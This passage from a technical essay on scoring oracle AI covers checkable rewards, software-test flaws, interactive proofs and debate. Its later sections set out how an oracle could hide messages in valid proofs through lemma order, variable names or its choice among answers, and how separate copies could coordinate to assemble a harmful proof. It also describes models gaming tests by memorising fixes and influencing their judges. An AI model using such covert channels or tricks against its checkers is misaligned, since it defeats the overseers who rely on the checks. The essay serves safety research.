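where $L(p)$ is its length in bits and $P_i$ is the probability it gave to the number of days that mouse $i$ actually lived. The oracle earns more for a lower total. A program with no insight spreads its bets evenly over 1,024 days and pays 10 bits per mouse, or 1,000 in all. The lookup table pays nothing for errors but at least 1,000 bits for its own length, so it gains nothing.

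This scoring is too strict for Miller's small study, though. A program that narrows each forecast to 256 days needs 8 bits per mouse and saves 200 bits in total, so the program must be shorter than 200 bits, or 25 characters. No program that reads plain language is that short. With 10,000 mice, the same forecasts would save 20,000 bits and leave room for 2,500 characters. The operators could also let the program use a standard language model without counting the model's length, provided that model has not seen the results either.

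The surest protection is to score the program on mice whose records have never left the laboratory. Even then, the score is only a rough measurement. If the program is right to within a month for 70 of 100 mice, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 80%. The operators also need fresh mice for later episodes, because every score reveals a little about the records, and a learning system that receives many scores can gradually fit its programs to those animals.

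Miller's other program has one minute to predict the result of a month-long training run. If the run hasn't happened yet, the oracle cannot have seen its outcome. But a single run gives only one number to compare, and a program that always predicts a typical result may come close by luck. Training the same system again from a different random start can also give a different result, so even a perfect method would be slightly wrong.

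### Software tests

Programmers check code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what they expected. This is easy to automate, and many developers use such tests to train and compare language models. But a test covers only the cases somebody thought of.

SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real programming problems, was a standard measure of AI coding ability. A model reads a description of a bug and has to fix it, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI chose the problems in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three experts reviewed each candidate. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. That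 rate doesn't apply to all 500, because the engineers reviewed only problems that were hard for o3, but it means that at least 16% of the whole collection is faulty.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a working repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that wasn't in the description. For example, one description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests also checked the repair of two others.

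A model can pass such tests if it has seen the original solution. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled the software's release notes, which named a parameter that the tests required but the problem description did not clearly specify. An oracle graded on these tests would score higher by remembering or guessing what the test authors expected than by writing a sound repair.

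OpenAI recommended a newer collection, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems are broken. AI agents working under human supervision identified 200 broken problems, and a separate group of engineers identified 249. The engineers judged that in 9.4% of all the problems, the main fault was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete repair could pass, while the agents put this at 4.1%. This fault is more worrying for an oracle than tests that reject good work, since people may install a bad repair because it passed, whereas rejecting good work wastes an answer.

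Operators can improve on a fixed list of tests by drawing random inputs after the program is in the buffer. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has less than a 1% chance of passing 500 random tests. But a program that misbehaves only on one particular 64-bit number would almost certainly pass billions of random tests. To rule out such a flaw, operators would need the oracle to supply a formal proof that the program meets its specification for every input.

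*The Verification Horizon*, a June 2026 paper on rewards for coding agents, argues that checking complicated software has become harder than producing it. It also argues that every checker is a stand-in for what people want, and that training a model against a checker widens the gap between them. This fairly describes software tests, because users rarely write down everything they expect from a program. It hardly applies to factoring, where multiplying the factors tests exactly what people asked for.

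### Simulators and protein energies

A simulator lets a computer score designs for bridges, engines or walking robots without building them, but a design can score well without doing what people wanted. When Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures in the 1990s, he selected some for how fast they moved, and tall ones appeared that gained speed by falling over. The simulator had treated gravity correctly, but Sims wanted creatures that walked. A search for high scores also tends to find designs that benefit from errors in the simulated physics. An oracle's operators could test each design in several independently written simulators, but they would still have to build a prototype before relying on the design.

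Protein folding has the same difficulty. A protein is a long chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, usually close to the one with the lowest energy. The oracle could submit a position for every atom, and a program could compute the energy. If the computed energy is below a given value, the submission is a certificate that the protein has a shape with such an energy, but it does not prove that the real protein takes that shape. The energy difference between a folded and an unfolded protein is small because large forces nearly cancel, so a slight error in the energy formula can favour the wrong shape.

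A better check compares the oracle's answer with a protein's shape that a laboratory has measured but not yet published. Researchers have tested prediction methods this way since 1994 in a regular competition called CASP. The check is like scoring predictions against the old mouse records, and it works only for proteins that somebody has already measured, which are the ones people least need an oracle for. It is mainly useful for testing the oracle, or for scoring a general prediction program that people can then apply to other proteins.

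### What makes a subject suitable

These cases suggest four conditions for scoring an oracle by machine:

1. People can write down the whole question, including everything that a good answer must satisfy.
2. The check is cheap, and repeating it gives the same result, or at least results that vary by a known amount.
3. An answer that passes has the property people wanted.
4. The score does not depend on outside events that readers could influence.

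Factoring meets all the conditions. The mouse predictions meet the fourth because the mice lived and died years ago. However, passing on 100 mice supports only a cautious conclusion about other mice. Software tests and protein energies usually fail the third.

Jason Wei gives a similar list for training AI in general. People should agree on what a good solution is, and the check should be fast, handle many solutions at once, track their quality closely, and distinguish finely between better and worse ones. He proposes a "verifier's law" that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. This seems too strong. Passwords are easy to verify, but a guess with 11 of 12 characters right fails like any other wrong guess, so the result doesn't show that it was close. Georgiev and colleagues saw a milder form of this when AlphaEvolve sometimes struggled on problems where the score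 did not improve gradually.

Many important questions don't meet these conditions. In Wei's example, someone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that if science relies on automatic evaluators for discovery, it will cover only the subjects that have them, and that complex biology, clinical medicine and social science often lack evaluators that are cheap, clear and reliable.

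People can make more subjects checkable by turning rules into code. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI system send a machine-checkable proof with each answer, showing that the answer follows from signed documents and published rules. In one example, a tax calculation, the proof can show that the tax is correct for the income on the form, but not that the income is real or that the programmers translated the tax law correctly. The paper leaves both problems outside its method.

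### New patterns in old data

Giammona added a third, incomplete idea to his two entries in *Contest*. The oracle would search existing data for new patterns, such as unknown phenomena in astronomical records. He liked this idea because the oracle would not suggest new actions or experiments. He saw that the oracle might report something trivial, and he could not say how a computer would judge whether a pattern was new.

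The idea satisfies the fourth condition, since the data are already on disk. It fails the first, because nobody has written down what "new" means. Compression offers a partial definition. Let $L_{\text{old}}$ be the number of bits needed to describe the data with the help of every theory the operators have put into code, and let $L_{\text{new}}$ be the number needed when the oracle's program is added, including the length of that program. The oracle then earns

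$$L_{\text{old}} - L_{\text{new}}.$$

The oracle scores nothing for a pattern that existing theories already describe, because the pattern saves no bits. A chance pattern is unlikely to save more bits than are needed to state it.

But the largest savings may come from dull patterns. Suppose a telescope's camera becomes slightly less sensitive whenever it warms up. This affects every measurement, so a program that corrects for it saves many bits. A planet that dims one star for a few hours every ten days affects only a handful of measurements, so accounting for it saves very few. The oracle would score far higher for finding the camera fault than for finding the planet. The fault counts as new under the formula, but it isn't what astronomers hoped to learn.

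Giammona suggested choosing at random among several datasets on the same subject. This would help with the camera, because its fault would not appear in pictures from another telescope. It would also exclude a rare event that only one telescope recorded. The operators would still have to put everything astronomers already know into code, or the oracle could earn rewards for rediscovering textbook facts.

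He also worried that a false theory might fit all current observations and lead people to do something dangerous. A compression score cannot rule this out, because two theories can describe the existing data equally well but predict different results for an experiment nobody has tried. People would have to treat the oracle's pattern as a hypothesis and test it.

### Checking informal reasoning

People have traditionally needed an expert to judge whether a pattern is interesting or whether an argument in ordinary language is sound. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* says that in mathematics, an AI method needs either a proof that a computer can confirm or a specialist to certify the result. Language models are now a third option, because they can read and score informal arguments.

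A model that reads a whole solution and returns one number gives people little to inspect. In one design from 2026, a program rewrites the solution as a series of small steps. Each step needs a justification, such as a citation, a calculation or a fact given in the question, and language models judge the steps separately. The solution fails if anything changes between steps without a justification. This makes it harder to slip in an unstated assumption, and people can later see which steps the judges accepted.

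The judges can still be wrong, and they may repeat the same mistake. If they routinely accept a certain kind of false citation, an oracle that can predict this can use one whenever it lacks a real argument. Because the judges have to read the oracle's text, an oracle could also write text that influences them in ways unrelated to the argument, and the reward would again depend on a reader's reaction, even though the reader is a machine.

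A language model is safer in a supporting role than as the judge that sets the reward. If the oracle's answer is a factorisation or a satisfying assignment, an exact checker can decide the reward. Once the reward is final, language models can examine any explanation that came with the answer and flag doubtful steps before people read it.

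## Interactive proofs for answers too hard to check alone

When a logical formula has no solution, an oracle can't submit a certificate as simple as a satisfying assignment. Many unsolvable formulas have short proofs, but nobody knows a kind of proof that is short for all of them, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. "White can force a win" is similarly hard to certify, because a winning strategy needs a reply to every defence.

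An interactive proof can settle such claims without a certificate. A checker with little computing power asks a powerful but untrusted prover random questions, then accepts or rejects the claim. If the oracle is the prover, the whole exchange is between two machines, and the operators can decide the reward before anyone reads any of it.

### Questions the prover cannot foresee

Suppose the oracle claims that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks the oracle which network the shuffled copy came from. If the networks differ, a powerful oracle can always tell. If they are the same, the copy contains no information about the coin toss, so the oracle can only guess. It would guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million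 attempts. Michael Sipser uses this example in his course on the theory of computation at MIT.

The randomness is essential because if the oracle could predict every question, it could write out the whole exchange in advance, and the transcript would be an ordinary certificate.

A proper interactive proof has two properties:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest prover that follows the rules convinces the checker. In the simplest definition it does so with probability 1.
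- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover, however powerful or dishonest, convinces the checker with a probability above some small number $\delta$, the soundness error.

With 20 questions about the networks, $\delta$ is $2^{-20}$. The soundness guarantee holds for every possible prover, so people can rely on it without knowing anything about the oracle's motives or abilities.

### Sum-check on a small example

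The sum-check protocol lets a prover convince a checker that a long sum has a certain value. Take

$$g(x,y) = x + y + xy$$

and do all arithmetic modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 97. If $x$ and $y$ can each be 0 or 1, $g$ takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 3, and the sum is 5. A checker could easily add four numbers itself, but the same method works when there are far too many to add.

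1. The prover states the sum and sends a polynomial in $x$ alone, which should be $g(x,0) + g(x,1) = 3x + 1$.
2. The checker makes sure that the message is a straight line and that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum.
3. The checker draws a random number from 0 to 96, say 10, and puts it in place of $x$. The prover must now defend the value of its line at 10.
4. The prover sends a polynomial in $y$, which should be $g(10,y) = 11y + 10$, and the checker tests it in the same way.
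5. The checker draws another random number, say 20, and works out $g(10,20)$ itself. It accepts if the prover's second line has the same value at 20.

A prover that claims the sum is 6 can't send the honest first message, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. It has to invent a line that gives 6, such as $4x + 1$. The two runs then look like this:

| | True claim: 5 | False claim: 6 |
|---|---|---|
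| First message | $3x + 1$ | $4x + 1$ |
| Values at 0 and 1 | $1 + 4 = 5$ | $1 + 5 = 6$ |
| Value at 10 | 31 | 41 |
| Second message | $11y + 10$ | $21y + 10$ |
| Values at 0 and 1 | $10 + 21 = 31$ | $10 + 31 = 41$ |
| Value at 20 | $230 \to 36$ | $430 \to 42$ |
| Checker's own $g(10,20)$ | 36 | 36 |
| Result | accept | reject |

The lying prover passes every test until the last one. It escapes only if the checker draws a number at which a false line meets the true one. Two different lines meet at no more than one of the 97 possible values, and $4x + 1$ meets $3x + 1$ only at 0. If the checker had drawn 0 in step 3, the prover would have had a true claim to defend and could have answered honestly from then on. The chance of this is at most 1/97 in each round, so the chance of escaping is at most 2/97, or about 2%. The cryptographer Jonathan Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, gives the general bound as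 the sum of the highest powers of each variable, divided by the number of values the checker can draw from.

The prover must send each message before it has the next random number. If it had the number 10 in advance, it could send $54x + 73$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6 modulo 97 and which meets the true line at 10. Operators therefore have to keep the random number generator, like the rest of the checker, out of the oracle's reach.

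An error of 2% is too high for training. An oracle that made 10,000 false claims could collect about 200 rewards. If silence earns nothing, a penalty of more than 2/95, or about 0.021, for each rejected claim makes silence better than a false claim. It is better to replace 97 with a much larger prime, which makes the chance of accepting a false claim almost zero and adds little computation.

### From formulas to sums

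To use sum-check on a logical formula, the checker turns it into a polynomial. "True" becomes 1 and "false" becomes 0. "Not $a$" becomes $1 - a$, "$a$ and $b$" becomes $ab$, and "$a$ or $b$" becomes $1 - (1-a)(1-b)$. The polynomial then equals 1 for every assignment that satisfies the formula and 0 for every other, so its sum over all assignments is the number of solutions. To prove that the formula has no solution, the oracle proves that the sum is 0. (The prime has to be larger than the number of assignments, or a formula with exactly 97 solutions would also give 0 modulo 97.)

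For a formula with 300 letters and 1,000 brackets of three letters each, a prime just above $2^{300}$ is large enough. The exchange takes 300 rounds and about 11 megabytes of messages, and the checker never has to go through the assignments. A false claim has less than one chance in $10^{84}$ of passing.

### What IP = PSPACE promises

IP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have an interactive proof with a fast checker. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. In 1990, Adi Shamir used the ideas behind sum-check to prove that the two classes are the same.

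If a computer with moderate memory could in principle find an answer, a sufficiently powerful oracle can convince a fast checker of it, even when finding the answer would take longer than the age of the universe. This applies to both "yes" and "no" answers, and to perfect play in many games with a limited number of moves. An interactive proof could show that the first player wins against every opponent, whereas a match can only show that a program beats certain opponents. People can also use such proofs to force a single permitted answer, which limits what an oracle can hide in it.

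The theorem applies only to formal questions. It does not help with "Is this medicine safe?" until somebody has translated the question into mathematics, and a mistranslation does as much harm as a badly written theorem in Lean.

The theorem also puts no limit on the prover's work. According to MIT's *GKR Protocol* (2026), a set of lecture notes, the prover in Shamir's construction needs at least

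$$2^{S \log T}$$

steps to prove the result of a computation that takes $T$ steps and $S$ units of memory. A computation with a million steps and 1,000 bits of memory finishes almost instantly on a laptop, but proving its result this way would take around $10^{6000}$ steps.

An oracle could therefore have the right answer and still be unable to prove it interactively. Heule, Kullmann and Marek, for example, proved their result about red and blue numbers without trying all $2^{7825}$ colourings, but a prover running sum-check in the obvious way would have to add up a term for each one. Operators should not take an oracle's failure to prove a claim as evidence that the claim is false.

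### Doubly efficient protocols

A doubly efficient protocol limits the work of both the prover and the checker. If the computation takes $T$ steps, the honest prover's work must stay within a fixed power of $T$, and ideally close to $T$. The checker must do far less work, ideally an amount roughly proportional to the length of the question, plus a small amount that grows with a power of $\log T$. Soundness still holds against dishonest provers with unlimited computing power.

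Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum published the best-known protocol of this kind, GKR, in 2008. It treats a computation as a circuit, a stack of layers in which each gate combines two values from the layer below. In a simple version, the checker would ask for the two values that feed the output gate, pick one at random, ask for the two values that feed it, and continue down to the inputs, which it already has. If the output is wrong, at least one of the two values feeding it must be wrong too. But there might be only one wrong value in each pair, and the checker would then have to pick it at every layer to catch the error. In a circuit of 20 layers, that happens about once in a million runs.

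GKR replaces the values in each layer with a polynomial. A false value for a single gate then changes the polynomial almost everywhere, so checking a random point is very likely to reveal it. The protocol uses sum-check to turn a claim about one layer into a claim about the next, until the only remaining claim is about the inputs. For a circuit with about a million gates in 20 layers, the whole proof is a few kilobytes, according to the MIT notes.

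The number of rounds and the checker's work both grow with the number of layers, so GKR saves the most work when many steps can run in parallel, and little when each step has to wait for the one before. GKR also doesn't make hard problems easier to solve. If the only known way to show that a formula has no solution takes $2^{300}$ steps, GKR's prover has to do close to that much work, which makes it as useless as Shamir's prover for that formula.

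### Questions that depend on human judgement

Sum-check needs the whole computation in mathematical form, because the checker evaluates it at random numbers such as 10 and 20. A computation that consults an expert or searches the web does not have this form. For example, an expert can judge whether a clause in a contract is sound, but cannot give a verdict for a point between two clauses.

In their ICML machine learning conference paper *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask how much a single prover can still achieve. In their model, the prover and the checker can both put questions to an outside source, such as a human expert or a database, without knowing how it produces its answers. (Complexity theorists also call such a source an "oracle", but this is unrelated to oracle AI.) The checker should ask far fewer questions than the full computation requires. Their example is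 a long legal contract written by a language model, which would cost too much to have an expert read in full.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no protocol can do this for every computation. If the result depends on each of many unpredictable answers being right, the checker has to confirm them all. Chen and colleagues therefore add one of two assumptions.

One is that the computation is robust, which means that its result stays the same if a small share $\varepsilon$ of the source's answers changes. Human judgement is unreliable anyway, they argue, so a result that depends on every single verdict would not mean much. People can often add robustness by asking several experts and taking the majority view. Their most efficient protocol for this case works as follows:

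1. The prover runs the whole computation and records every question to the source and every answer.
2. It sends the checker a short cryptographic fingerprint of this record, after which it can't change the record without being found out.
3. It proves that the computation gives the claimed result if the recorded answers are right.
4. The checker picks $2/\varepsilon$ entries at random, puts the same questions to the real source, and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

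If the computation uses 10,000 expert verdicts and tolerates errors in 1% of them, the checker needs only 200. If more than 1% of the recorded verdicts are false, the chance that all 200 look correct is below 14%. Checking 600 reduces that chance to about 0.2%.

The other assumption is that a low-degree polynomial describes the source's answers. The checker can then catch false records by comparing two polynomials at one random point, as in sum-check, so it asks the source only one question. Chen and colleagues note that any database can be turned into such a polynomial. But the checker may ask about a point that is not an entry in the database, and the standard way to compute the polynomial's value there uses the whole database. Somebody trustworthy has to do that computation, which is a large task for a database the size of the web.

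Both protocols rely on cryptography, so they are sound only against provers with realistic computing power. This limit may matter for an oracle that is better at breaking codes than its makers. Chen and colleagues also give a version for robust computations that is sound against provers with unlimited computing power, but it needs more questions when later questions to the source depend on earlier answers.

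The contract example also has two problems that a mathematical question does not. First, an honest prover must fill in the record before anyone asks the expert, so it has to predict the expert's verdicts very accurately. If it gets 0.5% of them wrong, the final result is still right, but there is only about a 37% chance that all 200 spot checks succeed. Second, while the reward is still undecided, the expert reads passages that the oracle wrote, so the oracle has a reason to write passages that persuade the expert, which it could not do to a database.

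### One prover or two debaters

The main alternative is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposite claims, and a weaker judge decides between them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, shows that debate can verify any computation that takes a reasonable number of steps, using an amount of human judgement that stays constant however long the computation is. Here too, the AI systems must simulate human judgement very accurately.

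Chen and colleagues prefer a single prover because debate needs two systems with equal abilities and the right incentives, and one of them has to be truthful. That last condition depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. They also cite obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds an argument whose flaw is very hard to find.

These are serious objections, particularly for oracles. Two copies of one oracle might cooperate instead of exposing each other, which can't happen with a single prover. But debate covers far more computations, since it needs neither robustness nor a low-degree source. Chen and colleagues' protocols also require people to have a full description of the computation they want checked, and the researchers leave open what to do when nobody knows how to carry out the task.

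### Models trained to prove their answers

A model may give a correct answer without being able to prove it. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model with 6.3 million parameters to do both. They call a model "self-proving" if it usually gives an answer that it can prove to a fixed, hand-written checker.

The task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 30 and 42, the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair 3 and −2, because $3 \times 30 - 2 \times 42 = 6$. The checker confirms this equation and makes sure that 6 divides both numbers. Any larger common divisor would also have to divide 6, which is impossible. Amit and colleagues compared several ways of training:

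| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not tested |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards from the checker | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that also show intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

When trained only on examples of accepted proofs, the model failed to prove almost two in five of its answers, although nearly all its answers were right. An oracle with this record would lose much of its reward because it couldn't prove correct answers. Rewards from the checker helped, but took about four million training steps. Training on the intermediate steps of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor worked better and took only 100,000 training steps.

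The paper's theory covers exchanges with many rounds, but this experiment used one message and no random questions, so the proof is an ordinary certificate. The results show that a model can learn to supply certificates, but the experiment did not test whether it can answer a checker's random questions.

No one appears to have published a run in which a frontier model acts as the prover in sum-check, GKR or Chen and colleagues' protocols. Chen and colleagues list experiments as future work. Amit and colleagues note that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards later applied their reward method to full-scale language models, though in such training a checker usually scores a finished answer without asking questions.

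Researchers have also given the checker's role to a language model. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies checkers that learn, and *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses existing language models as both prover and checker, without further training. The second paper claims no formal soundness or completeness, because a model checking answers near the limit of its own ability may reject good arguments or miss flaws in bad ones. With such a checker, an oracle's operators would lose the main benefit of an interactive proof, a guarantee that holds against every prover.

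An ordinary program may be able to act as the prover in place of a frontier model. In GKR, a program can produce the prover's messages because they follow mechanically from the computation. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar approach to claims about how a model performs, with the model's owner supplying the proof. Chen and colleagues note that related cryptographic proofs are already widely used. With a program as the prover, the oracle's task would be to find a method of solving the problem that is fast enough for the program to run.

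## What a correct answer can still carry to its reader

When a checker accepts a proof, people know that the theorem follows from the axioms. But a theorem usually has many valid proofs, and the oracle chooses which one people will read. It can use this choice to send a message without changing the proof's score.

### How much room a proof has

A long proof relies on smaller results called lemmas. If 20 lemmas don't depend on one another, the oracle can put them in any order, and it has

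$$20! \approx 2.4 \times 10^{18}$$

orders to choose from. The choice carries $\log_2(20!) \approx 61$ bits, enough to spell any 12 letters. With only three lemmas, A, B and C, the orders ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA could stand for the numbers 0 to 5, and a reader who knows the code can look up which number the oracle meant.

The oracle can pass information through many choices besides the order. If it picks each of 100 variable names from a list of 32, the names carry another 500 bits. It can also take a detour where a direct step would do, or write to the reader in plain English in a comment, which Lean ignores.

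A coded message does nothing unless somebody decodes it. One participant in *Contest* imagined a helper who searches an AI's published proofs for instructions and acts on them, expecting a reward. The participant was half joking, but another AI system that reads the proof could do the same. Comments and suggestive lemma names can influence a reader directly, without a helper.

Some questions have only one correct answer, which leaves the oracle no choice that could carry a message. For example, 8,051 has only one pair of factors greater than 1, so if people ask for the smaller factor first, the only correct answer is 83 and 97. But if a formula has 1,024 satisfying assignments, the oracle can send 10 bits by choosing which one to give. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010) makes the same distinction, pointing out that an AI that solves a problem with several solutions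 can influence people through its choice of solution.

Programs are riskier than proofs because people run them. Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) gives the example of a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies and is also a destructive AI. The formal specification for a sorting program might require that the output contain the same items as the input, in the right order. A program could meet this specification and also send a copy of every list to another computer, because the specification doesn't mention the network. A game-playing program that wins inside a sealed container may likewise behave differently once people take it out.

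### Armstrong's objection in the contest

One entrant in *Contest* wanted an oracle to solve mathematical problems so that its owners could sell the solutions. The entrant assumed that a correct proof in a formal language could not hide a message. Armstrong replied that this is never safe to assume. He said he could easily hide messages in valid proofs by adding extra lemmas and steps, and that people would struggle to tell which steps were unnecessary, especially if the oracle reworked the main argument around them.

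The entrant then proposed a more elaborate design, in which several oracles with different random starting conditions work on the same problem, without any information about the outside world that might help them coordinate. A program shows people the proof only if all the oracles produce the same one, and otherwise deletes everything. Another oracle checks the proof for hidden messages and outputs 0 or 1. The entrant compared the design to making a campfire with nuclear weapons, and was still not sure about it.

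If two honest oracles each put 20 independent lemmas in a random order, their proofs will match about once in $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ attempts, so the program that compares outputs would delete nearly every good proof. The comparison can work only if a rule determines which valid proof every oracle should give. Another participant doubted that agreement would prove honesty even then, since dishonest oracles may also agree if one lie benefits them more than any other.

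The message detector needs examples to learn from, and a participant asked how anyone could collect them without first running a dangerous oracle. Researchers could write proofs with hidden messages, but the detector would then learn only the tricks they had thought of. A well-made code is also very hard to detect in principle. If the oracle scrambles its message before encoding it in the order of the lemmas, that order looks like any other to someone without the key.

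### Accepting only one proof

The participant Gurkenglas suggested in *Contest* that the oracle be required to give the shortest proof. Another participant proposed putting proofs in a fixed order and requiring the oracle to give the first one available to it. Together, these rules make the canonical answer the shortest correct proof, with ties broken alphabetically. The question then determines every character of the answer.

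Somebody still has to confirm that the proof is the shortest. For a proof of 1,000 characters in an alphabet of 100 symbols, a checker that tried every shorter text would have to try about $10^{1998}$ of them. Gurkenglas wanted the oracle to give the checker a second proof, never shown to people, that no shorter proof exists. That would be a good solution if such proofs were available, but a commenter on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* thought that in general there is probably none short enough to check, however clever the AI is.

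Operators can get part of the benefit more easily with a clean-up program. It deletes comments, renames variables by a fixed rule, removes lemmas that the proof never uses and sorts the independent ones alphabetically. This destroys the 61 bits in the order of the lemmas and the 500 bits in the variable names. As Armstrong pointed out, the program can't remove a useless lemma that the oracle has built into the main argument. It also leaves any information carried by the choice between two different arguments. If a proof has 1,000 places where two steps would work equally well, up to 1,000 bits remain after the clean-up. One participant in the contest expected that the proofs only an advanced AI can find will often be very long, with many such places.

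Gurkenglas also entered a scheme that limits the oracle's choice of answer. Suppose a question has 1,024 acceptable answers, and a default random draw would pick each with probability 1/1,024. The oracle submits a program that draws one of these answers at random, together with a proof that no answer comes up more than $c$ times as often as it would by default. With $c = 1$, all 1,024 answers are equally likely, and the oracle has no influence over which one people get. With $c = 4$, it can restrict the draw to 256 answers, which gives it two bits of influence. Each doubling of $c$ adds one more bit.

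A low $c$ is hard to satisfy, because the oracle must know most of the acceptable answers before it can draw from them evenly. People who choose $c = 4$ also assume that a random pick from any quarter of the answers would be safe. Gurkenglas warned against raising $c$ step by step until the oracle responds, because an oracle that cooperates with itself across episodes could stay silent until people had given it as much influence as it wanted.

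### Motive and opportunity

Readers can't affect the oracle's reward under either the counterfactual reward or scoring before release. An oracle that optimizes only for this reward therefore has no incentive to choose a proof with a message over one without.

It has no reason to avoid one either. All valid proofs earn exactly the same, so if the oracle has any other aim, however faint, that aim can settle which proof it gives at no cost to the reward. A small bonus for brevity would help. For example, a valid proof of $\ell$ characters could earn

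$$1 - \frac{\ell}{10^9}$$

as long as it is shorter than a billion characters. Extra lemmas then cost the oracle something, although a different order of the same lemmas still costs nothing. An oracle with a strong outside aim would simply pay the price.

One participant in *Contest* thought that training a system to be a counterfactual oracle would probably fail, because most systems that training could produce would care about more than the erased case. Another called an oracle with any ulterior motive incredibly dangerous, even if the motive was only to give future oracles more power to make their answers come true. If they are right, operators can't rely on the reward to keep messages out of the answers, and they need a design that limits what even a hostile oracle can send.

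### Christiano's one-bit filter

*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* starts from the worst case, an extremely intelligent genie in a bottle that wants to destroy human civilisation. People can either destroy the genie or release it into a world from which it can't reach them, and it cares more about which of these they do than about harming anyone. The real counterpart would be an AI that wants above all for someone to press its reward button before its punishment button.

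The genie gives its proof to an automatic filter, and people learn only whether the proof passed. That is one bit, the same as operators see after an erasure. People can rebuild a whole proof from such bits if they have enough genies:

1. They ask a genie for a proof of length 1. After rewarding or punishing it, they ask a new genie for a proof of length 2, and continue until one succeeds.
2. They ask the next genie for a proof of that length that begins with 0. If it fails, they take the first bit to be 1.
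3. They settle every later bit in the same way, with a new genie each time.

No single genie picked the result, which is the shortest proof the genies could find and the first in order among proofs of that length.

Christiano counts two questions per bit, so a proof of a million bits takes two million. He also describes a shortcut that needs only about 80 questions for a proof of a trillion bits. About 40 of them find the right length, with each question halving the range of possible lengths. The filter then adds random conditions, each of which about half of all texts satisfy. If 1,024 proofs are valid, ten such conditions leave about one. Finding the right number of conditions takes roughly another 40 questions. The filter can then let a whole proof through, because the genie has only one that will pass.

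The filter requires a valid proof, so a genie can't fake a success. It can only withhold a proof it has. Christiano argued that no genie would do this, because withholding a proof would bring the punishment it most wants to avoid. Commenters replied that the genies might coordinate without communicating, if each can work out how the others reason. They could all aim for the first proof that contains a certain harmful message. If the harmless proofs begin with 0 and the harmful one begins with 1, the genie asked about 0 stays silent, and people write down a 1. In this way, people would assemble the harmful proof themselves.

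Christiano defended the scheme by arguing that a genie that cares only about which button people press first has no reason to make the sacrifice, because nothing later genies achieve can make up for its loss. But he could not prove that a rational agent would reason this way. An AI might suspect that it is in a simulation, and that somebody will press the real reward button only if the simulated AI holds back. He later added a note to the post saying that the scheme does not work at all.

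*Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* deals with a different leak. A computer gives off heat and radio waves as it works, which a very capable AI might find a way to use. Christiano proposed running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run an encrypted program without decrypting it. The check on the answer is encrypted too. The operators first decrypt a single bit that shows whether the answer passed, and decrypt the answer only if it did. The encryption was very inefficient in 2010. It also doesn't stop the AI from sending information through its choice among valid answers, because people read an accepted answer in full.

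### The provability oracle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a design called the Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, named after a standard set of axioms for mathematics. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI sends a proof from these axioms to a verifier. The verifier outputs 1 or 0, and thermite then destroys it.

Yudkowsky reaches this design through an imagined argument in which a defender of oracles keeps adding restrictions to satisfy a sceptic. At one stage the defender suggests that the AI could output a single bit saying which of two policies is better for the world. The sceptic rejects this because nobody can check the bit, and a hostile AI could pick the policy that helps another hostile AI later. The theorem version also outputs one bit, but it is safer because the AI can't get a 1 without a valid proof. The sceptic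 agrees that this design might work.

A 2022 proposal for an NP-Oracle extended the idea to every question whose "yes" answer has a certificate. It also described an IP-Oracle, which uses interactive proofs to let the checker confirm "no" answers too. As in Christiano's scheme, people can rebuild a canonical answer by asking yes-or-no questions.

### A three-bit example

Say that an answer consists of three bits and that 011, 100 and 110 are valid. The canonical answer is 011, the first in order. Three questions are enough to find it:

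| Question | Correct reply | Bits known so far |
|---|---|---|
| Does any valid answer begin with 0? | yes | 0 |
| Does any valid answer begin with 00? | no | 01 |
| Is 010 valid? | no | 011 |

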